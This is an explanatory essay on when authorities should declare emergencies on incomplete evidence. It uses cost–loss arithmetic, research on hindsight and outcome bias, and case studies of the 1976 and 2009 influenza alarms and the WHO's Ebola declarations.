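# When to Declare an Emergency on Incomplete Evidence

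## Declaring early or waiting: the decision and its arithmetic

An emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a body with the authority to make it, that an emergency exists. Governments and international organisations issue declarations about epidemics, floods, famines and wars, and each one changes what other people may or must do. Some allow a minister to close schools or requisition buildings. Others release money, such as the federal relief funds that become available to a state when an American president declares a major disaster there. A declaration can also bind people who had no part in it. In many American states, a governor's declaration brings price-gouging laws into force, which make it illegal for a shopkeeper to raise the price of water too far.

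Declaring an emergency also sends a signal. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) after taking advice from an expert Emergency Committee. The recommendations that follow do not legally bind any country, so much of a PHEIC's effect comes from raising the alarm. Matt Boyd, in a commentary for New Zealand's Public Health Expert Briefing, compares it to a fire alarm. People who see smoke tend to stay put for fear of looking silly, but once the alarm sounds they can leave without embarrassment.

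Declaring an emergency is separate from responding to it with measures such as vaccination, evacuation or food convoys. A health ministry can trace contacts and order vaccine without a declaration, and a declaration can lead to nothing if nobody acts on it. Signing one costs almost nothing, but the border closures and staff diversions that follow may cost a great deal. The threshold for declaring can be low if a declaration only opens options. But if it automatically triggers the expensive response, the declaring body is deciding on both and has to count the cost of both.

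The decision is hard because many dangers grow during the days or weeks it takes to verify them with further evidence, such as a laboratory test, a survey or a reading from a second sensor.

### Two errors and a threshold

A body that must decide on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, declaring or responding to a danger that does not materialise, or it can miss a real emergency, either by never declaring it or by declaring too late for the response to do most of its good. With imperfect evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Eva Regnier calculated this trade-off for Atlantic hurricanes in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008). Officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and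 in some places over 90%. Even careful officials face these rates, because cities take days to empty and nobody knows that far ahead precisely where a storm will land.

How likely must the emergency be before acting makes sense? Call the cost of acting C, the harm that acting would prevent B, and the probability of a real emergency p. Whoever acts pays C for certain and saves B with probability p. On average, then, acting pays when pB is greater than C, or

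p > C / B.

Meteorologists call this the cost–loss rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though up to nine in ten cries might be false. In the fable, the villagers gave up on him after two or three false alarms. American negligence law uses the same comparison. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant may be liable for skipping a precaution that cost less than the injury multiplied by its probability.

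Acting early seldom prevents all the harm from a real emergency. Suppose acting now causes a loss of 5 units, a real emergency causes a loss of 100 if everyone ignores it, and acting now prevents 60 of that 100. The units could be billions of dollars or any other measure that puts both sides on one scale. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, acting now leads to an average loss of 5 + 40p, because the 5 is certain and a real emergency would still cause a loss of 40. Never acting leads to an average loss of 100p. The two are equal at p = 5/60, about 8.3%, and above that probability acting now has the lower average loss.

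To apply a threshold of 8.3%, a body has to turn its evidence into a probability, which it can do with Bayes' rule. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is in a real emergency than in a harmless event. Suppose that one in a hundred events of a certain kind is a real emergency. A report nine times likelier in a real emergency would raise the odds from 1:99 to 1:11, a probability of about 8.3%. The emergency would still be improbable, but the body would have reached its threshold for acting. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, a model posted on an online forum, concludes more generally that, for a signal of fixed reliability, the best alarm level depends only on the prior probability and the ratio between the cost of the event and the cost of the remedy.

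### What a week's wait is worth

Declaring now should usually be compared with waiting, not with never acting, because an official who declines to act on Monday can still act on Friday. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, criticize the standard cost–loss treatment of storms for leaving out the value of waiting for a better forecast.

Suppose waiting a week would settle the question for certain but reduce the preventable harm from 60 to 30. If there is no emergency, waiting leads to no loss. If there is one, the body loses 5 by acting a week late and 70 from the harm it can't prevent by then, 75 in all. The expected loss is therefore 75p from waiting and 5 + 40p from acting now. These are equal when 35p = 5, so the threshold for acting now rises from 8.3% to 1/7, or about 14.3%. If the danger moves faster and only 10 is preventable after the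 week, the expected loss from waiting is 95p and the threshold falls back to 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| Still preventable after a week | Average cost of waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (delay loses nothing) | 45p | 100%, so always wait |
| 30 | 75p | 14.3% |
| 10 | 95p | 9.1% |
| 0 | 100p | 8.3% |

Waiting saves the body the 5 it would lose by acting on a false alarm. If the emergency is real, waiting allows harm that immediate action would have prevented. The body should act now if the odds of a real emergency exceed 5 divided by that harm, which is 5/30 in the slower case and 5/50 in the faster one.

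The chance to learn more before acting is a reason to wait, but that reason weakens the faster a harm grows. If a body puts the probability at 10%, acting now costs 9 on average, while waiting costs 7.5 in the slow case and 9.5 in the fast one. Waiting is therefore better in the slow case and acting now is better in the fast one, even though the evidence and the cost of acting now are the same. An outbreak that doubles every three days is about five times as large after a week. Such growth may also make the response more expensive, since there are more contacts to trace and more districts to close. If late action costs 15 instead of 5 in the slow case, waiting costs 85p and the threshold for acting now drops from 14.3% to 11.1%.

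The calculation so far assumes that the week brings certainty. Suppose instead that the later evidence detects only 80% of real emergencies and also gives a positive result in 10% of harmless events, and that declaring then can still prevent 30 of the 100 in losses. A body that waits and then follows the result loses 75 in each emergency it catches, 100 in each it misses, and 5 for each false positive. Its expected loss is 80p + 0.5(1 − p), which lowers the threshold for declaring immediately from 14.3% to about 11.4%. The threshold falls further as the later evidence gets less reliable, and returns to 8.3% if that evidence is worthless. Even accurate evidence is worthless for this decision if no result would change what the body does. Independent evidence from a second source is much more useful than a repeat of the first, and this difference is especially important in missile warning.

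A body can also shorten the time its response takes. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to estimate the benefit of responding faster. When a decision must be made 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in that lead time can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Stockpiling vaccine or speeding up evacuation therefore gives officials more time to gather evidence before deciding, as well as reducing harm once the virus or storm arrives.

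### What the simple rule leaves out

The most obvious gap is p, because nobody has a long record of similar events from which to estimate the probability for a new pathogen or a new kind of AI system. But the rule requires knowing only whether p is above or below the threshold. If the lowest credible estimate is 20% and the threshold is 8%, the decision doesn't depend on whether p is 20% or 60%. The gap matters when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point to expert forecasts of AI progress that differ by orders of magnitude. They propose that governments stop ranking dangers by likelihood and ask which powers and skills would help across many different crises. In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost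 every decision rule they tried. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so it does little more than illustrate the method.

That approach helps a government prepare, but it helps less with deciding whether to declare on the day. Governments can partly address this by agreeing thresholds in advance, an option Mengesha and colleagues also discuss. If a specified event occurs, a specified measure follows, and nobody has to predict when the event will happen. People can still dispute where the threshold should lie or whether an event has crossed it.

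The rule also treats each alarm as if it were the only one. People who have answered several false alarms may ignore the next. Roulston and Smith accounted for this by letting the share of people who heed a warning depend on the forecaster's threshold for issuing one. Their simplest version assumes that forecasts of every probability are equally common and that compliance equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. The best threshold for a cheap precaution then rises to about 58%, however small the ratio of cost to loss. That is close to the 60% that the UK's weather service was using for its early warnings of severe weather.

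Roulston and Smith's other results do not support general caution about alarms. When they modelled rare events and an audience that heeds only near-certain warnings, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5%, because forecasts of rare events are hardly ever near-certain. The large savings, over 50% in the best case, came with fairly frequent events and audiences fairly tolerant of false alarms. They also concede that how compliance responds to false alarms is poorly understood. For rare catastrophes, then, fear of crying wolf seems a modest reason to raise the threshold. They would prefer forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to those who bear the costs.

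The rule also allows only full action or none. Often a staged response is possible, with low-cost or reversible steps taken now and the costly ones held back until more is known. In the slow case, suppose a preliminary step, perhaps tracing contacts and putting hospitals on notice, costs 1 and keeps 50 of the 60 units of harm preventable through the week. Taking that step, then acting fully if the danger proves real, has an expected cost of 1 + 55p. That is lower than the cost of simply waiting when p is above 5%, and lower than the cost of immediate full action until p reaches about 27%. The staged response is therefore better than either declaring or simply waiting at both 8% and 14%. Boyd cites Auckland's three-day lockdown in February 2021, which followed three community cases of COVID-19 and ended once officials had checked for further spread. Tiered alarms apply the same idea to the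 declaration by giving it several levels.

Boyd also argues that a body can always scale down an overreaction quickly but cannot undo a late start. This is truer of a short lockdown than of a mass vaccination or a missile launch. Responses can themselves do harm, some of it permanent. If the response in the example carries a 2% chance of causing a separate loss of 200, its expected cost rises from 5 to 9, and the now-or-never threshold rises from 8.3% to 15%. The harm may also fall on people whom the emergency would never have affected, which a sum of costs and benefits doesn't show.

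Finally, the person who decides has a career and a reputation, and may expect more blame for one error than for the other. A personal penalty of 10 for a false alarm, in the same units, raises that person's now-or-never threshold from 8.3% to over 21%. A penalty of 40 for a missed emergency instead lowers it to 5%. The danger is the same in both cases. Decision-makers have reason to fear blame. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a review of research on hindsight, recounts the aftermath of the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed about 300 people six days after a group of scientists and an official had met to assess the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and shortened the official's sentence, but experts on later panels will still remember the original convictions.

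### The precautionary principle

Environmental law deals with incomplete evidence through the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version mainly rules out the argument for waiting just because we are not sure yet, which the arithmetic above also rules out. Stronger versions require precaution against any credible threat of catastrophe, or require those who call an activity safe to prove it. The case for them rests on irreversibility. A society can survive a string of false alarms and learn from them, but some missed emergencies leave nobody able to learn. When probabilities are unknown, averaging over outcomes may also give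 false reassurance about those emergencies.

The main criticism of the precautionary principle is that its strong versions forbid everything. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that there are risks on every side, so a rule against taking serious risks forbids the precaution as well as the danger. Closing a border, for example, may keep out a virus but also medicine. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on one risk and overlook the others. Defenders usually respond by limiting the principle to catastrophic harms and excluding precautions that carry comparable dangers. This is reasonable, but it again requires rough estimates of probabilities and costs. The narrower principle then differs from the cost–loss rule mostly in how much extra weight it gives the worst case, and the arithmetic doesn't determine that weight.

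### Judging the decision afterwards

If the threshold is 8.3% and the evidence supports a probability of 10%, declaring is right, even though nine in ten such declarations will be false alarms. A fair review has to be able to conclude that a declaration was both right and a false alarm. It should reconstruct what the body knew on the day, what probability that evidence supported, what losses the available options would have involved, and what the rules required, then ask whether the choice was sensible given all that. But reviewers know the outcome, and two lines of psychological research suggest that they have great difficulty setting it aside.

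Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was told a different one, so three of the four sentences were false. Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students gave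 an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won rated the detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 for relevance on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a memo in an official inquiry can look like a clear warning once the disaster it warned of has happened. Trying to disregard the ending did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher. Even invented endings had this effect, so it should apply to false alarms too. A reviewer who knows that the danger came to nothing will be inclined to think that anyone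 could have foreseen that.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. One, with 890 participants, found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. In one of these, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Kamin and Rachlinski list other demonstrations of the bias, among surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters, so the evidence for it does not come only from this experiment. But the mixed results are a reason to trust the 10.8 points less as a measure of its size.

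Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which a reviewer may have the probability exactly right but still marks the decision down because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it by telling participants the odds. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. Twenty undergraduates rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway.

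A later experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the choice between acting and verifying. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat at once only if the probability reaches 20%. The available test catches 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to about 17%, so the test cannot change the treatment and is not worth its cost and danger. Forty-one participants rated the physician on a scale from −30 to 30. A physician who skipped the test scored −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. A physician who ordered it scored 16.8 and 11.2. Participants penalized physicians for bad luck and rewarded them for gathering evidence that could not have changed the treatment. Officials who expect to be judged the same way have a motive to ask for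 another survey, even when it could not change their decision.

Twenty people is a very small sample, but the finding has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 participants, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. At most 44 thought otherwise, and they too rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

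Kamin and Rachlinski tested for hindsight bias in a decision based on the cost–loss rule. Seventy-six Stanford students heard evidence about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a winter bridge operator to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The instructions said the operator was worth hiring if the yearly probability of a flood exceeded 10%. Of those who heard the case as a planning decision, 24% would have hired the operator. Others heard it as jurors in a lawsuit after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. The difference between a planning meeting and a trial may account for part of the gap. The judge warned some of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone. Discouragingly, 56% of those jurors still found the city liable.

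Telling reviewers to be fair is probably not enough. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the more successful attempts to reduce hindsight bias made people write down reasons why events might have gone otherwise, and even those did not remove it. Reviewers could also assess the evidence before they learn the outcome, but that is impossible for a famous emergency. The best protection is for the deciding body to record, on the day, the probability it assigned, the options it considered and its reasons for choosing among them.

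Reviewers can still make some use of outcomes. Baron and Hershey accept that when a reviewer cannot find out directly what the decider knew, a bad result can be a clue. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when an outcome has that kind of value. Results over a series of similar decisions can also show whether a body's probabilities are accurate, but this takes many decisions. If a body rightly declares at a 10% probability each time, there is about a 12% chance that twenty declarations in a row will all be false alarms.

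## The swine flu alarms of 1976 and 2009

The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009 both ended in less harm than officials had feared. In 1976 the United States government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a virus that then did not spread. In 2009 the WHO declared its first PHEIC over a virus that spread around the world but killed far fewer people than pandemic planners had prepared for. Harvey Fineberg, a physician and scholar of health policy, co-wrote a review of the first alarm and chaired the main review of the second.

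### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One of them refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza cases were caused by A/Victoria, that winter's ordinary strain. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine influenza virus in samples from four men, including the one who had died.

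*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is the fullest account of what followed. Joseph Califano, a new health secretary, commissioned the study after the programme collapsed. The CDC had good reasons to worry. The virus seemed to have passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Scientists also believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Many specialists thought pandemics came roughly once a decade, and the last one had begun in 1968.

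By early March investigators had confirmed 13 cases, including the one death. Blood tests pointed to many more infections. Neustadt and Fineberg put the number at up to 500 recruits, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at more than 200. Either number meant that the virus had spread from person to person, but only inside one crowded base. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 19,000 people there, about a third of them recruits. Doctors searched the surrounding towns, other army camps and foreign countries and found no similar spread.

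On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisory committee met to decide what to recommend. Everyone agreed that a pandemic was possible, and Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist who attended, thought it very likely. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they had not debated these numbers at the meeting. Some weeks after it, a few of them gave figures anonymously to academics who were surveying experts, as a favour to a colleague and not as advice to the government. Because Neustadt and Fineberg collected these recollections of 2% to 20% after the pandemic had failed to arrive, hindsight may have lowered the range.

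David Sencer, the CDC's director, turned the committee's advice into a nine-page memo, which he finished on 13 March. He recommended that the government spend $134 million to buy vaccine for everyone and organise its use through the states and private doctors. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and said the government had about two weeks to decide "go or no go". His version of the cost–loss rule was that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

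The deadline was partly real, because manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the supply for the coming winter. Sencer and Millar explain that farmers usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, after which production could not restart for several months.

As officials passed the warning up, they made it sound more certain. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was and heard that the probability was unknown. He considered that enough reason to act, and later said that no politician could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only 2% or 5%. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it would kill a million Americans that year.

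Nobody on the advisory committee had predicted this. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, likewise reports that no one at the meeting equated the virus with that of 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some members may have made separate low estimates of the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be severe. If each estimate was 2%, the combined chance of another 1918 would be one in 2,500. Sencer and Millar maintain that the CDC had deliberately played down 1918 and that Mathews's staff revived it. Their account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gives the 1918 death toll among its opening facts.

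President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, so on 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and everyone raised a hand. He then offered to hear any doubts in private. Nobody came forward, though one of the experts later regretted keeping quiet. Ford went straight to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

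### Forty million vaccinations

The programme ran into trouble well before anyone was vaccinated. In June, field trials showed that single doses worked poorly in children. A few days later, the insurance industry announced that it would not cover the vaccine's manufacturers. In 1974, a court had upheld a $200,000 award to an infant who caught polio after vaccination, ruling that the company had not given an adequate warning. The insurers feared the cost of defending even baseless claims from 200 million people. Without insurance, the manufacturers kept their vaccine in bulk and refused to bottle it.

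The CDC had partly foreseen this and proposed a law on liability for vaccine injuries in January, before the Fort Dix outbreak. Sencer and Millar recall that the proposal came back with a handwritten note saying this was not a problem. Congress had little interest in helping drug companies until early August, when a mysterious and deadly illness struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was suspected for several days, until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August, but the scare had increased support for the bill. On 12 August Ford signed a law under which people would bring injury claims against the federal government instead of the drug companies.

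Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died shortly after visiting the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, and most states soon resumed. By 16 December the programme had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, gives 43 million, and Sencer and Millar give 45 million. Neustadt and Fineberg leave out millions of people vaccinated by the armed forces and veterans' hospitals, which may account for the difference.

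In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. The CDC took little interest in a single case, but more reports followed. By 14 December it knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had received the vaccine in the month before they fell ill. Two days later the government suspended the programme. In January 1977 the estimated risk of the syndrome for a vaccinated person was about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the estimated risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinated people would have roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

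Sencer and Millar argue, surely rightly, that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk if swine flu had been spreading. But by December the search for swine flu had turned up only a handful of human cases since Fort Dix, most of them in people who had caught it from pigs.

### One decision or two?

Neustadt and Fineberg's central criticism is that Sencer combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it, when he could have kept them separate. The egg supply set a deadline only for making it. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the advisory committee, had tried to raise the difference on 10 March. He asked at what point, in the spread of the disease and in the preparations, the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a *New York Times* reporter who was there, nobody answered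 him. He was not among the scientists Ford consulted two weeks later.

The omission mattered more as the year went on. In July, with the liability dispute unresolved, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the top health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists felt the odds were falling each week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, no one can say that an unknown probability has fallen. They recommend attaching numbers to such judgments or, if doctors refuse, at least agreeing in advance what evidence would change the plan. For example, Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a given size.

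The CDC argued against holding the vaccine in reserve because a pandemic could spread faster than people could be vaccinated. Its staff estimated that vaccinating the country would take two to three months, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two, and a vaccinated person needs two weeks to build up immunity. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have finished vaccinating in six weeks to two months in a real emergency. Neither side had tested its estimate. The CDC's staff study assumed that clinics would close on Sundays, which seems inconsistent with preparing for a pandemic like that of 1918.

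The cost–loss rule has to be applied to the two decisions separately because their costs and deadlines were so different. Suppose the feared pandemic was like that of 1968, which killed about 34,000 Americans according to *heading off the next pandemic*, an online article on past outbreaks. Suppose also that half the country received the vaccine in time and that it prevented 70% of deaths among them, as specialists then expected of influenza vaccines. The vaccine would save about 11,900 lives, and it cost about $100 million. If the government valued a life at $500,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, manufacturing was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 1.7%. Even the lowest of the private estimates was above that, and counting illness and lost work would reduce the threshold further. Waiting a month for more evidence would probably have meant having no vaccine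 by winter. On these assumptions the decision to manufacture was sound, and Neustadt and Fineberg do not object to it.

Injecting the vaccine could also harm healthy people. At the rates estimated in January 1977, vaccinating a million people would cause about nine non-fatal cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, on average, half a death. If each non-fatal case counts as a tenth of a death, the total harm equals 1.4 deaths. Vaccinating the same million before a pandemic like that of 1968 would prevent about 110 deaths. If a stockpile would be useless once the virus returned, as Sencer's staff more or less believed, waiting would mean losing all 110 lives, and vaccinating at once was justified if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1.3%. If a stockpile could still save three-quarters of them, the threshold was about 5%.

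Given private estimates of 2% to 20%, immediate vaccination was therefore defensible in March, though the decision could have waited. By October the case was much weaker, because the southern hemisphere's influenza season had passed without swine flu. If a virus capable of causing a pandemic had a 90% chance of appearing somewhere in that time, its absence would lower a probability of 10% to about 1.1%, below both thresholds. These calculations leave out the cost of running the clinics, the other work that health departments put off and the damage to the CDC's reputation, all of which count against vaccinating. They also use side-effect rates that nobody knew in advance, although the head of the CDC's surveillance centre had expected some neurological complications.

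The programme's defenders can dispute the 90% figure. Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 months passed between an early outbreak at an army base in Kansas and the widespread outbreaks of late summer, so a quiet spring proved little. In 2006 Kilbourne still held that immediate vaccination, not stockpiling, had been the right policy given the science available. Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They had run the CDC and its vaccination programme and had reputations to protect, yet they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating is open to serious debate, which is close to Neustadt and Fineberg's position.

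More cautious plans were available. Britain set up a programme for people at high risk and bought a small stockpile. Canada's national advisers recommended vaccination for about half the population, leaving out healthy children and most adults between 40 and 65. In June Sabin, who had backed Ford in March, called for holding the vaccine in reserve and training local volunteers who could inoculate a neighbourhood within a day or two. This staged response was rejected partly because state officials thought their plans had gone too far to change.

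### A pandemic defined by spread

In April 2009 laboratories found a new H1N1 influenza virus, with genes from pig viruses, in patients from California and Mexico. Early reports from Mexico described severe pneumonia and deaths among young adults. On 25 April Margaret Chan, the WHO's Director-General, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on the advice of an Emergency Committee. It was the first PHEIC declared under the rules that created the category, which took effect in 2007.

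The WHO also had a separate six-phase alarm for influenza. Phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people well enough to cause community outbreaks. Phase 5 required such spread in two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6, a full pandemic, required community outbreaks in a second region. Chan announced phase 4 on 27 April, phase 5 on 29 April and phase 6 on 11 June. None of these steps depended on how ill the virus made people. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, a history of American preparations, describes the same practice of defining a pandemic by the extent of spread rather than lethality. When Chan announced phase 6, she described the pandemic as moderate in severity.

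One good reason to base an alarm on spread is that laboratories can confirm it within days, whereas severity is hard to judge early on because deaths lag behind infections and many mild cases never reach a doctor. Neustadt and Fineberg had pointed out in 1978 that no laboratory test could predict how deadly a new strain would be, so confirming another 1918 meant waiting for people to die. But the harm a response can prevent depends on both spread and severity, and an alarm based on spread alone reaches its highest level for a mild pandemic as well as a catastrophic one. This mattered more because several European governments had signed advance contracts that activated their vaccine orders when a pandemic was announced, so for them declaring phase 6 was close to deciding to spend the money.

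The 2009 pandemic was mild by historical standards. *Heading off the next pandemic* lists between 8,870 and 18,300 deaths in the United States and 18,500 worldwide, compared with a million worldwide in 1968–69. The 2009 worldwide figure must be far too low, since the upper American estimate nearly equals it. It counts only laboratory-confirmed deaths, and later modelling put the toll in the hundreds of thousands. Even so, many governments had bought far more vaccine than their citizens wanted.

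Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, charged that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new one. The WHO had dropped the requirements that the virus be new and cause severe disease, they said. They blamed rigid planning, not a conspiracy. Others suspected that drug companies had influenced the WHO. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. That month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO's secrecy. The WHO had withheld the names of its Emergency Committee members, so outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest.

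### How the reviewers judged a mild outcome

Fineberg's international committee reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. In its view, critics who inferred a hidden commercial motive had overlooked how strongly public health officials want to prevent disease. That desire was also plain in 1976, when one adviser told the CDC's committee that anyone who believed in preventive medicine had no choice.

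On the disputed definition, the 2011 committee concluded that the WHO had always meant to define a pandemic by its spread. But one of the WHO's web pages had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and staff changed the wording during the outbreak without explanation, which naturally looked suspicious. The committee also faulted the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, making its pandemic phases too complicated and having no consistent measure of severity. Fineberg had raised a related problem in 1978, when he and Neustadt complained that Sencer had hinted at severity in his memo while discussing spread, and that Mathews had then treated the two as the same thing.

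The two reviews handled the mild outcome differently. The 2011 committee stated that fair criticism of the WHO could rest only on what was known at the time. Neustadt and Fineberg set no such rule, and they sometimes relied on hindsight, as when they called the scare over the Pittsburgh deaths "perfectly predictable" although hardly anyone had prepared for it. But in their main argument they guarded against outcome bias by asking whether a more limited programme would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned, and they concluded that it would. They also had stronger grounds for criticism than the later committee, because in 1976 officials did not revise their plan as months passed without an outbreak, whereas in 2009 the virus kept spreading, as the WHO's phases required.

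Reviewers can also overlook a slow response when the outcome is mild. In 1976 the first vaccinations came just over six months after Ford's announcement. American officials in 2009 had studied that episode, but *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) still found a mismatch between the government's messages, media coverage and what the public believed about the vaccine. Poorer countries had to wait for donations, and most of the 78 million doses the WHO sent to 77 countries arrived too late to do much good. Fineberg's committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

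## Ebola in 2014 and 2019: declarations that came late

After the 2009 pandemic, critics accused the WHO of raising the alarm too readily, but over Ebola they accused it of waiting too long. The virus spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, and in some outbreaks it has killed up to 90% of patients. In 2014 the WHO declared a PHEIC four and a half months after announcing an outbreak in West Africa. For a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it took more than eleven months. In both cases its experts knew well before the declaration that the outbreak was serious, but they held back largely because of the effects they thought a declaration would have.

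### The rule for a PHEIC

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, set out two steps. First, the government of the country where an event occurs answers four questions in Annex 2: whether the event seriously harms public health, is unusual or unexpected, has a significant chance of spreading abroad, and might well lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. According to *Global Public Health Security*, a government that answers yes to at least two must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must also report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the answers.

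In the second step, the WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a PHEIC. To qualify, it must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. According to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, a Director-General who thinks an event qualifies consults the affected country and then an Emergency Committee. The committee, which only advises, can also propose temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers as they leave an infected area.

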